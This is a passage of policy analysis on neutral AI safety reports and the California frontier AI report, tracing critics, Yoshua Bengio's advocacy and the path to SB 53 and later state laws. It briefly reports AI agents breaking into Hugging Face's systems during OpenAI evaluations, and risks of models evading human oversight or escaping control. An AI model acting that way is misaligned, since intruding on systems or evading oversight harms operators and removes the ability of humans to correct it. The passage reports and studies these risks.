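Critics of the neutral reports disagree about whether they are too negative or too positive. In 2024, Ireland's nominee found the interim version of the international report too negative, and in the June briefing India's delegate asked the UN Panel to give the opportunities of AI as much attention as the risks. Some eminent scientists reject the most extreme risks altogether. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has dismissed warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence. In the 2026 edition of the international report, Bengio and colleagues answer that experts largely agree on the core findings, although some questions still divide them.

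Ressa thinks consensus makes reports too mild. She told the Assembly that when 40 scientists have to agree they "build toward the center", and that delegates should treat the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". No member could veto the majority's view in the preliminary report. Any member could have recorded a disagreement at the end of it, but none did. Complete agreement makes the findings harder to dismiss, but readers can't tell which stronger claims the group considered and dropped.

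A different objection comes from people who want to hold companies responsible. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argued that the panel's definition of AI avoids mentioning the people who develop and train it. The definition resembles those of the OECD and EU, but he wrote that it makes designers even less prominent. He found this inconsistent with a later passage of the preliminary report that traces harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. In his view, the panel's apparent attempt to be neutral was itself political.

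Salvaggio's example is good, because definitions in UN documents tend to reappear in laws and other reports. But a definition of a technology doesn't have to assign blame for it, and the passage he praised shows that the panel was willing to discuss human decisions elsewhere. The panel could also answer most of his objection by rewording the definition, without recommending anything.

Other critics have focused on the members' connections. Four of the 40 have their main jobs at large American technology companies, and Oweke doubts that the panel can avoid industry influence. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Ressa had told the Assembly in June that members continually disclose conflicts of interest and that the panel strictly limits who can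 see its documents or attend its meetings. These connections give sceptics a reason to look for altered findings, but they don't show that anyone altered one.

These complaints are about tone, definitions, members and money. A panel that followed a rule against recommendations would still have to defend its choices on all four.

### California's two camps

The California report had to win acceptance from people who had disagreed over SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The bill had divided both companies and researchers, including some who later worked on the report. Fei-Fei Li, one of the report's three co-leads, had publicly opposed the bill, while Bengio, who reviewed the draft, had publicly supported it.

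Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, praised the March 2025 draft, and so did Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had criticised the bill. Anthropic also responded favourably, noting that many of the recommendations matched what it already did.

The praise from former opponents is impressive, though the working group's draft was fairly easy to praise. It took no position on any bill, so Wiener could read it as support for new legislation and Ball as a more modest alternative to SB 1047. Anthropic already largely met the draft's call for transparency, so it had little to lose and could gain if less open competitors had to catch up.

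There was more disagreement in the consultation, as the working group's summary of the complaints shows. Because the group kept individual responses private, readers can't match the complaints to particular companies, trade associations or safety groups. Privacy probably made the comments more candid, but it also means the public statements give a more favorable picture than the full set of responses would.

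Even so, the report shows that experts can give advice without losing the support of either side in a recent political fight. Its advice was mostly broad principles, and both sides could hope to influence the details later. Keeping both sides' support would have been harder if the report had recommended bringing back SB 1047 or abandoning the idea.

### Bengio as chair and campaigner

Bengio, the scientist most closely associated with neutral AI reports, is also a prominent advocate of regulation. On 23 September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that the dangers of AI are "real and imminent". Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, called for several specific measures:

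- Developers should have to convince independent experts of a system's safety, both before they train it and before they release it.
- They should keep watch for security incidents and report every one.
- Governments should license frontier AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.
- Developers should have to carry liability insurance.
- International agreements should guarantee that AI is safe by design.

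Three months earlier, Bengio had explained to the General Assembly why his panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, makes no recommendations. Two days before the speech, the panel had published a brief about AI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the accompanying press release, explains that the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, and does not treat that uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable. In his speech, Bengio acknowledged that the future is uncertain and debated, but his tone was much more urgent than the panel's. The text on his website doesn't mention the panel or say in what capacity he was speaking.

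Bengio has sometimes been more careful. In an interview with Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) at the launch of the 2026 international report, he argued for an international agreement on AI but said he was speaking as a researcher, not as chair.

There are good reasons to think his campaigning weakens the reports. Listeners may not remember which role he was speaking in, and a diplomat who heard him in both might reasonably conclude that the neutral findings are the first half of an argument for licensing. As chair of the international report, he had authority over its scope and the choice of writers, and a reader who knows what policies he wants can suspect those choices even if he made them fairly. The *Nature* experiment adds to the worry, because the readers who least expected the journal to take sides lost the most trust when it did.

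Bengio also holds several official positions, and Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, objects that nobody has shown that they checked how these roles interact. He points out that the UK government gave Mila, the institute Bengio founded, a £720,000 contract without competition to support the international report. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a British research programme that later granted up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit he founded and where he leads the funded project. The government says the board plays no part in choosing grants, but it did not answer a parliamentary question about how members had declared their interests. Kahl directs his questions to the institutions. He makes no allegation against Bengio and thinks each appointment may be sound.

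One defence of Bengio is that he doesn't hide his views. A stealth advocate, in Pielke's sense, passes off advocacy as science, but anyone can read Bengio's speech and compare it with the reports. He also can't write the reports alone, because the international report's writers share full discretion over its content and many outsiders review the drafts. On the UN Panel, he has one vote out of 40.

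His colleagues don't all talk as he does. At an event in New York two days before his speech, Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Ressa wanted a more nuanced discussion than one about killer robots. They were responding to former employees of AI companies who had predicted human extinction, not to Bengio, who spent the same event distinguishing what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate. Because its members disagree in public, the panel is harder to dismiss as one man's campaign.

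Banning chairs from advocacy would also have drawbacks. Many leading scientists would refuse the job, and those who accepted would still have opinions, which readers would find harder to discover. A remedy with fewer drawbacks would be for Bengio to state his role at the start of every speech, as he did in the interview, and for the institutions to publish how they handle his other interests.

So far, nothing shows that the speech changed anyone's trust, and the earlier record suggests that governments tolerate Bengio's advocacy. He publicly supported SB 1047 in 2024 while chairing the international report, and the governments behind the report continued to back it. The American refusals don't fit the criticism well. The United States backed the 2025 edition despite his support for the bill, and it voted against the UN Panel in February 2026, a month before the members elected him co-chair.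 Officials may still privately discount what he says. If so, this could show in their response to the panel's next annual report, which will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. His last documented term as chair of the international report ended in March 2026, so a successor who doesn't campaign publicly would offer a useful comparison.

### What "broader" can mean

Measured by the number and variety of governments, the neutral reports have much broader acceptance. Twenty-nine countries joined one, and 117 voted to appoint the experts for the other, including countries as hostile to each other as Russia and most of Europe. However, these governments accepted only a process for collecting evidence. Several would have had to reconsider if Bengio's team had recommended licensing, since they disagree about whether to regulate AI at all.

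The California report appealed to a much smaller range of people, nearly all of them concerned with one state's laws. But its supporters included people who had just fought each other over a bill, and a company that any new rules would cover. The report also gave advice, and supporting advice commits people to more than supporting a summary of research does. Neither report needed approval from the other's audience, which included China for the report by Bengio's team and a company lobbyist in Sacramento for the one by Bommasani and colleagues.

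The neutral reports have broad support, but the US government is an important exception. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so a report that 29 other governments accept can still lack the support of the government best placed to regulate those companies. California also has authority over many of them, and the people there who would have to write, obey or enforce a law were at least willing to discuss the same set of principles.

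## How the California report's recommendations became law

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, on 29 September 2025. He had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, and the working group had finished its report in June. The new law repeats parts of the report almost word for word, so its drafters had plainly read the report. It is harder to tell how different the law would have been without the report, because many of the law's provisions were already in SB 1047.

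### The bill Newsom rejected

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt a safety protocol before training such a model, be able to shut it down completely, and hire outside auditors to check their compliance. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and set auditing standards. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence. The bill also included whistleblower protections and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, summarises these provisions and reprints much of the veto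 message.

Newsom agreed in that message that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that SB 1047 focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether people would use a model in high-risk settings. He also wanted any solution to be informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning evidence of what AI can do and how fast it is improving.

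Read literally, that is a request for evidence, and a report without policy recommendations could have met it. But Bommasani and colleagues devoted only a few pages to the evidence on capabilities and risks, and most of their report to what the state could do.

### A small bill grows

Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047, introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. The early version, which the Senate passed 37–0, dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute and left room to add the working group's findings. On 8 July, three weeks after the final report came out, Wiener added the core of the present law. His amendments would require large developers to publish their safety protocols, report on the risks of each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents.

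The Assembly's Judiciary Committee approved the bill 12–0 and its privacy committee approved it 10–0. These votes are weak evidence of support for the final law because they all came before the September amendments, and the Senate voted before the bill contained any transparency duties.

The privacy committee persuaded Wiener to accept further amendments in July, and quoted the report to justify several of them. Developers would have to publish the thresholds they use to decide that a model is dangerous, and the Attorney General would publish a yearly summary of incidents. From 2030, independent auditors would check every year whether developers followed their own protocols. The committee chose that date to give auditors four years to build up a market, partly because the working group's summary of public comments had described outside evaluation of AI as an immature field.

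The audit requirement was removed from the bill over the summer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis with the same title, was written for a hearing on 11 September and lists the changes in the 5 September version. The table gives the main changes.

| Provision | After the July amendments | In September |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
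| Annual revenue that triggers the full duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Who can change the definition of a covered developer | The Attorney General, by regulation | Only the legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Highest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Assessments of risks from models in use inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
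| Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) | Always reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |

The committee said the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns", but not all of them weakened the bill. The July text required large developers to write, implement and publish a protocol. The September text also required them to comply with it, and made noncompliance punishable by a fine.

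### Recommendations and provisions compared

The last column of this table follows the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold, and a "large" one also exceeds the revenue threshold.

| Subject | What the report advised | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclose, mostly to the public, how companies obtain data, manage risks, secure models and test them, and how people use the models after release | Large frontier developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. Other frontier developers publish only basic facts, such as a model's intended uses |
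| Incident reporting | Make it mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, and start with a short list of clearly defined harms | Frontier developers report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public may also report incidents |
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting people who report risks that break no existing law. Covering contractors would improve accountability but cost more | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Contractors get no protection |
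| Third-party assessment | Treat it as essential, and give independent researchers a legal safe harbour | Large developers describe their approach to outside assessment and how far outsiders took part before each release. They do not have to use any, and researchers get no safe harbour |
| Thresholds | Match them to the purpose of the policy. Do not use training compute alone, and be wary of ordinary measures of company size | More than 10^26 operations brings the basic duties. Annual revenue above $500 million as well brings the full set |
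| Updating | Make it possible to change both the numbers and the kind of measure | The Department of Technology recommends changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides |

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Bommasani and colleagues suggested no thresholds for deaths, injuries or damage, and many of their examples of harm, such as biased outputs, fall outside the definition.

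### Where the law departs from the report

SB 53's thresholds fit the report's advice badly. Bommasani and colleagues gave two reasons for caution about company-size tests. Small companies can build powerful models, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown, and a size test might also catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem, because a bank with billions in revenue is exempt unless it trains a model above the compute threshold. It doesn't avoid the first, because a company with $400 million in revenue could train one of the world's most capable models without publishing a safety framework. That company would still have to report incidents, but that duty depends on training compute alone, which the report specifically advised against.

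In July, the privacy committee's staff quoted the report's criticism of compute thresholds and offered the revenue test as the response. The test's $100 million figure had appeared in a transparency proposal that Anthropic published on 7 July. The criticism therefore helped to bring in a revenue threshold, although the same experts had cautioned against that too. But the committee wanted to spare start-ups, and Bommasani and colleagues had written in the report that a test based on staff numbers or revenue may be appropriate for that purpose.

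SB 53 follows the report's advice to start with a narrow list of reportable incidents, but not its advice to review the list and widen it as reports come in. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers the definitions of models and developers but not of incidents, so new kinds of harm will go unreported unless the legislature notices them on its own. The list is also too narrow for an early warning system. Bommasani and colleagues praised systems in other industries for collecting reports of near misses, but under SB 53 a developer whose model weights are stolen need not report the theft until somebody is hurt. The law sensibly leaves out their suggestion that developers who test enough before release could be exempt from reporting.

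SB 53 also omits two of the five areas in which the report recommended more disclosure. One is data acquisition, which an earlier California law, AB 2013, partly covers. The other is how models are used after release, including which industries use them and for what. Developers had scored worst on this in the transparency index the report relied on, and SB 53 requires them to disclose little more than a model's intended uses.

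SB 53's whistleblower section deals well with a problem the report identified. A company might release a model without following its own safety policy, which could be dangerous without being illegal, and an employee who reported it might have no protection. SB 53 makes it illegal for large developers to break their own safety frameworks, so a covered employee can report this as a breach of the law. But the section protects only staff whose job includes addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovers the same breach must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

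The report only set out the costs and benefits of including contractors, so removing them does not contradict it, but it does weaken outside assessment. The July version would have stopped developers from using contracts to silence the organisations that assess their models. The privacy committee pointed out in September that the final bill leaves auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its flaws) without whistleblower protection.

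SB 53 departs most from the California report by not requiring any outside assessment. The report summed up its approach as "trust but verify" and said that transparency is often insufficient without a way to check what companies disclose. The law gives companies a reason to be honest by punishing false statements about catastrophic risk and protecting some of the employees who could expose them, but it provides no routine independent check.

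### Traces of the report in the text

SB 53 begins with findings, in which the legislature explains why it is acting. It writes that the working group "has recommended sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence", and later cites the report, along with testimony at legislative hearings, on advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risk. Five other findings correspond to five of the report's eight principles, and the one on aligning incentives copies the fourth principle word for word.

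The small changes to the borrowed sentences are revealing:

- The report's sixth principle includes third-party evaluations among the tools for increasing transparency. The law's version leaves them out.
- The fifth principle supports transparency "given current information deficits". Those words were still in the July bill, but the final law omits them.
- The July bill referred to "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, much as the report did. The final law refers only to "concern".

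The last two edits made the findings less critical of AI companies and less certain about the danger. A legislature can change a finding for political reasons, and people who read only the statute will get a milder version of the working group's ideas.

The two committee analyses draw on the report even more heavily. Staff quoted it when discussing thresholds, transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers, and in July they quoted it at length to justify audits. They did not quote it in the part on CalCompute, which came from SB 1047. Their discussion of AI's dangers relied largely on other sources, including the International AI Safety Report.

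Some of the passages the staff chose were among the report's weakest. Both analyses and a letter from the bill's supporters repeat the unproven claim that combining mandatory and voluntary reporting collects the most evidence. The July analysis also reprints the unsupported "race to the top" prediction. The staff included both without comment, so legislators with dozens of bills to read would have had little reason to doubt them.

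The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom also wrote in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law "builds on recommendations" from the report. In the same announcement, the report's three co-leads said more cautiously that the law "moves us towards" the principles they had outlined.

All of these people had reasons to stress the link. Newsom could show that his study had been worthwhile. Wiener and the bill's sponsors (Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) needed the signature of Newsom, who had commissioned the report. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations, which opposed the bill, quoted the report to argue that whether SB 53 applies should depend on a model's risks instead of its developer's size. When both sides of a dispute cite the same experts, at least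 some of the citations are symbolic use. The sentences copied from the report into the bill's findings are better evidence of influence than praise is, but findings impose no duties on anyone.

### Did the report supply the content?

Most of the law's main ideas were familiar in Sacramento before Newsom appointed the working group. Wiener's SB 1047 already included safety protocols, whistleblower protection, outside audits, CalCompute and a threshold of 10^26 operations, and companies had voluntarily committed to publishing safety frameworks. The report added details and emphasis.

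The clearest borrowing with any legal effect is minor. Bommasani and colleagues recommended considering three things when choosing a threshold: how early a developer can tell whether it applies, how easily anyone can measure it, and whether outsiders can verify the result. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider the same three things in the same order when it recommends new definitions. The drafters are very unlikely to have arrived at this list independently. Because the department can only advise and the legislature may ignore it, the borrowing fits Carol Weiss's observation that research directly affects mostly small, technical decisions.

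The channel for the public to report incidents is another likely borrowing, because it matches the report's combination of mandatory and voluntary reporting. The clause that lets developers satisfy the incident reporting rules by following a federal rule at least as strict may be a third. Bommasani and colleagues had urged states to leave room for federal action that offers comparable protection. But companies also wanted to avoid conflicting rules, so this clause could easily have entered the bill without the report.

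The burden a provision placed on companies seems to be a better guide to whether it became law than how strongly the California report recommended it. The report called third-party assessment "essential", but the legislature dropped the audits. The legislature did enact a version of wider whistleblower protection, which the report said only that policymakers "may consider". In a letter reprinted in the privacy committee's September analysis, Anthropic supported the bill and noted that its requirements would formalise practices that many frontier companies already followed. Annual audits would have been a new burden, and they would have applied even to companies that had never agreed to one.

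### Did it narrow the bill?

SB 53 is much lighter than SB 1047. It creates no new board, does not forbid the release of any model and does not require developers to be able to shut one down. The report's emphasis on transparency gave Wiener a respectable model for such a bill. In its letter, Anthropic praised SB 53 for implementing "trust but verify" through disclosure instead of prescriptive technical mandates.

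However, the veto alone would probably have pushed Wiener toward a more modest bill, and the early version of SB 53 was already far smaller than SB 1047 before the working group had published even a draft. The report may have encouraged restraint relative to SB 1047, but after its final version came out, it led to an expansion of the bill the Senate had passed.

Opponents also used the report to argue for narrowing the bill again. Bommasani and colleagues had advised policymakers to focus on *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond that of older technologies such as search engines. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted this advice and asked Wiener to follow it more closely. The September text excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. The trade associations had also quoted the report's warning that publishing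 details of specific vulnerabilities could help attackers, and by September the bill required less detail from companies about their security.

The order of events suggests that the report helped opponents win these two changes, although companies would have had the same objections without it. Removing the audits went against the report's advice, so the report cannot explain that change. Its effect on the bill's strictness was therefore mixed, and industry hostility probably explains more of the September cuts.

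### Did it make the signature possible?

Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought it lacked a basis in evidence. Signing another bill by the same senator a year later, without a new study, would have looked like a reversal. With the report, he could say that he had asked for evidence, received it and acted on it. His office's announcement gives almost the same account, calling the report "an empirical, science-based analysis" and echoing the veto message.

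Newsom's earlier objection to SB 1047 supports this explanation. He had criticised that bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models, but SB 53 does the same and adds a revenue test, so its full duties apply to even fewer developers. The trade associations reminded Wiener of the objection in July. Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, so something other than its coverage must have made it acceptable to him.

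The report is only one possible reason the governor signed the bill. The new duties were also much milder, a leading AI company supported them, and Congress had still not passed a comprehensive law, which the governor's office gave as a reason for the state to act. Wiener thanked Newsom's administration for "working with us to refine the legislation", so the governor's staff had a chance to negotiate the text and might have obtained a bill he could sign without any help from scholars.

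Of the three effects, the report's influence on the bill's content is the best documented, but its influence on Newsom's decision to sign was probably the largest. He may have been willing to sign a light transparency bill even without the report, as he had written in his veto message that safety protocols "must be adopted". Still, the report made signing politically easier and gave Wiener a good idea of what the governor would accept.

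This effect also depends more on who asked for the recommendations than on the recommendations themselves. The same eight principles would have given Newsom much less political cover if scholars with no connection to him had published them. A policy-neutral report that he had commissioned might have given him some, since he asked for analysis in his veto message, but Wiener would have had to guess more about what kind of law the governor wanted.

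### The return of independent evaluation

SB 53 had mostly left out the report's recommendation on independent evaluation of AI. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, a law on that subject, which its author described as codifying a main recommendation of the working group. Recommendations can remain useful to legislators after the bill they were written for has passed.

The author's description does not prove that the report caused SB 813, because legislators have the same reasons as before to cite experts the governor chose. The legislature might well have returned to independent evaluation without the report, since the privacy committee's July 2025 analysis mentions three other California bills, AB 1018, SB 420 and AB 1405, that proposed requirements or a framework for AI audits. SB 813 does show that, a year later, a legislator still considered the report's support worth claiming.

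### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) was too early to have begun as a copy of the California report or SB 53. It had passed both houses of the state legislature by mid-July 2025, about a week after Wiener added the transparency duties to SB 53. At that stage, California's experts were learning from other states. Bommasani and colleagues mentioned bills in New York and Illinois that would make developers publish safety protocols and undergo annual audits.

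New York's law later moved closer to California's. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 required independent audits and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the privacy committee's staff. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by the trade publication The Paypers, reports that the final law will apply from 1 January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

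Both figures match SB 53, and neither comes from the California report, which proposed no fines and cautioned against ordinary measures of company size. New York therefore seems to have drawn on the statute, including its measure of company size, which the experts would probably have advised against. New York kept its own 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's usual 15 days.

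Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. This means that New York's final law does not require such audits, even if the earlier bill did. On audits, SB 315 is closer to the California report than California's own SB 53 is.

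Annual audits were part of the Illinois debate before the working group's final report appeared, as the report's summary of state bills shows. SB 1047 had proposed audits even earlier, while SB 53 could not have served as the model. Illinois legislators therefore did not get the idea from the working group, though those who wanted audits could cite its argument for outside assessment in support.

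## How lawmakers use reports that recommend nothing

The International AI Safety Report proposes no measures for legislators to copy, so comparing it with statutes shows very little overlap. Its findings reach lawmakers in other ways. Experts who do give advice build on them, legislative staff use them to explain a bill's purpose, officials abroad borrow the report's categories, and diplomats discuss the findings at summits.

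### Advice built on neutral findings

The California report is the best-documented case of a neutral report reaching a legislature through one that makes recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues took an account of AI's capabilities and risks from the 2025 international edition, along with a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a possible future AI that would at least match people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". They added that experts disagree about whether and when anyone can build such a system.

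The California Report on Frontier AI Policy then made recommendations, a step Bengio's team had ruled out. It argued that the gaps in the evidence were a reason to make companies disclose more. SB 53 enacted a version of that advice, but readers of the law alone would not learn that part of the reasoning began in an international report that made no recommendations.

The AI blog of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a more recent example. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) cites the international report for gaps in the evidence. For instance, researchers may know that AI can help with certain cyber tasks but cannot estimate how much more frequent or severe cyberattacks will become. The article also presents a short guide for policymakers, which three researchers developed with support from Mila. The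 guide advises governments to rely less on predicting each harm and more on making society resilient, by reducing weak points, limiting how far harm spreads and staying able to adapt.

Mila also helps to run the international report's secretariat, so the same institute supports a report that gives no advice and a separate guide that does. This arrangement is sensible because governments that want only evidence can ignore the guide, while those with few specialists of their own get some help. It works less well if readers notice the shared institute and treat the two documents as one campaign.

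### Two reports in one committee analysis

The staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used both reports in their September 2025 analysis of SB 53. The table shows what each report contributed to the analysis.

| Part of the analysis | International AI Safety Report | California report |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is and where it is heading | Definitions of AGI and AI agents, examples of what agents can do, and projected growth in training compute | The difficulty of defining a frontier model |
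| What could go wrong | Three categories of risk, the evidence dilemma, cyberattacks, and models that evade human oversight | Nothing |
| What the bill should do | Nothing | Marginal risk, thresholds, transparency, models in use inside companies, incident reporting and whistleblowers |
| Letters for and against the bill | Nothing | "Trust but verify" (Anthropic), and warnings about company-size tests and about disclosing vulnerabilities (trade associations) |

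The staff used the international report to describe the world and the California report to explain the bill. They took no measure from the international report, although they cited it slightly more often. Eight of their footnotes clearly cite it, and a ninth was probably meant to but mistakenly points to a one-sentence statement about extinction. Seven cite the California report, not counting two in the trade associations' letter.

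The three categories of risk come from the 2025 edition:

- *Malicious use*, when people use AI to cause harm, as in scams, cyberattacks and biological attacks.
- *Malfunctions*, when a model causes harm that its user did not intend, through false statements, bias or loss of human control.
- *Systemic risks*, which result from widespread use of AI and include job losses, dependence on a few companies, and damage to privacy and the environment.

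Legislators put only part of the international list into law. SB 53 covers only extreme forms of the first two categories and leaves out systemic risks. The bill deals mainly with the less established dangers. The staff noted that bias, deepfakes and job losses had already affected people, while the evidence for large-scale attacks and loss of control was weaker.

The staff quoted the evidence dilemma to justify that choice, giving both sides without saying which danger was worse. This is a clear example of conceptual use because the quotation gave legislators a reason to consider acting before the evidence was complete, but no reason to prefer this bill to another.

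Without the international report, the staff could probably have written much the same warnings, but they would have needed another way to organise them. For most of the dangers, they also cited other research, such as a classroom exercise at MIT in which chatbots helped students without specialised training identify four potential pandemic pathogens.

Neither letter reprinted in the analysis mentions the international report, while Anthropic and the trade associations both appealed to the California one. Lobbyists have less to quote from a document that takes no position on regulation. Such a document may be more useful to staff, who need a description of the problem that neither side will dispute. But the staff also introduced the international report by mentioning its Turing Award-winning chair and nearly 100 experts, so they were relying on its authority as well as its categories.

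### Rules and guidance outside California

The same three categories may also have influenced rules in China. According to Brookings' summary of a private discussion held by the Forum for Cooperation on AI in July 2026, participants believed that the categories appear in Chinese AI law and guide further work on tracking risks. If so, this is an important case of a neutral report influencing rules, because Chinese officials are much less likely to copy policy advice written for an American governor.

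The evidence is thin, though, because the forum does not identify its speakers and the summary does not name the law. The categories are also broad enough that Chinese drafters could have arrived at similar ones independently. Participants disagreed about how seriously Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risk, and some thought policymakers would need evidence of AGI before taking it seriously. Officials can adopt a list of risks without sharing its authors' opinion of which matter most.

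The summary also says that SB 53's incident reporting rules draw on both the California report and the international one. The committee's staff cited only the California report as their source for those rules, so any contribution from the international report was probably indirect. One of the law's findings is better evidence of the international report's influence. It mentions catastrophic risks from malicious uses and malfunctions, which are two of that report's three categories of risk.

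In Europe, people connected the international report to the rules at least as much as documents did. Bengio and Bommasani, who had both worked on the report, served as chair and vice-chair of separate working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. If the code and the report contain the same idea, the drafters may have found it in the report, or Bengio may have brought it to both. A citation would not show which happened, because he could have cited a report for something he already believed.

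### The Paris and New Delhi summits

Publishing both full editions just before international summits drew attention to them but left little time for the findings to affect what governments agreed. The first came out on 29 January 2025, and by 7 February the Council of the European Union (2025) was circulating the statement that governments were to adopt in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Some officials had seen the findings earlier, through the advisory panel or the interim version, but diplomats could hardly have rewritten a negotiated text to reflect a long scientific report in nine days.

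The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) had a different emphasis from the safety report, as its title suggests. Britain, which had commissioned the report, refused to sign the statement, partly because it thought the text did too little about national security. The United States did not sign either. Presenting evidence at a summit evidently does not commit the host, or even the report's sponsor, to respond.

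The second edition was published in February 2026, shortly before the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The summit's declaration organised cooperation under seven pillars, including human capital, wider access to AI and trustworthiness. Eighty-six countries and two international organisations supported it, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). It contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that the summit also produced two voluntary commitments on frontier AI.

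The declaration is poor evidence that the second edition had an effect, because a general call for secure and trustworthy AI does not depend on any particular finding. The American position is more informative, because the United States endorsed the declaration in the same month that Bengio confirmed the country had declined to back the report. The US government apparently found a loosely worded promise easier to accept than a detailed description of risks, even though the report gave no advice.

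### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN gave its panel a more formal route to governments by requiring it to present its findings at every session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as the Center on International Cooperation explains in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

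The main warning on the page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Brookings picks out two supporting findings. The first is that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control agents lag behind. The second is that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%.

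The report came out on 1 July, too late to set the agenda, because organisers had already spent months consulting on four themes: opportunities, unequal access, safety and human rights. *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, an account by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), describes how participants discussed the panel's findings under these themes. In the session on unequal access, Urvashi Aneja, who runs an Indian research studio, said that the lack of capacity to oversee AI was among the least discussed divides. The account also lists help that developing countries need, including with evaluations and incident reporting, so speakers were giving the kind of advice that the panel had withheld.

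The co-chairs' summary followed in September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies, lists four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI has great promise, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Large gaps in infrastructure, computing power and skills require investment and cooperation.
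- Governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout AI's life cycle.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The panel's main warning, about the growing gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk, is not on this list. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the discussions did acknowledge this gap. Delegates seem to have agreed more easily that it exists than on what to do about it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on an international law blog, found that governments' statements offered very little on where countries should deal with AI's risks to peace and security. It judged universal access to AI to be the theme most likely to produce commitments.

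Governments had already expressed this preference in the written consultations, before they read the report. They were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others chose safety. The preliminary report therefore did not visibly change governments' priorities, though two days of discussion less than a week after publication was a very short test.

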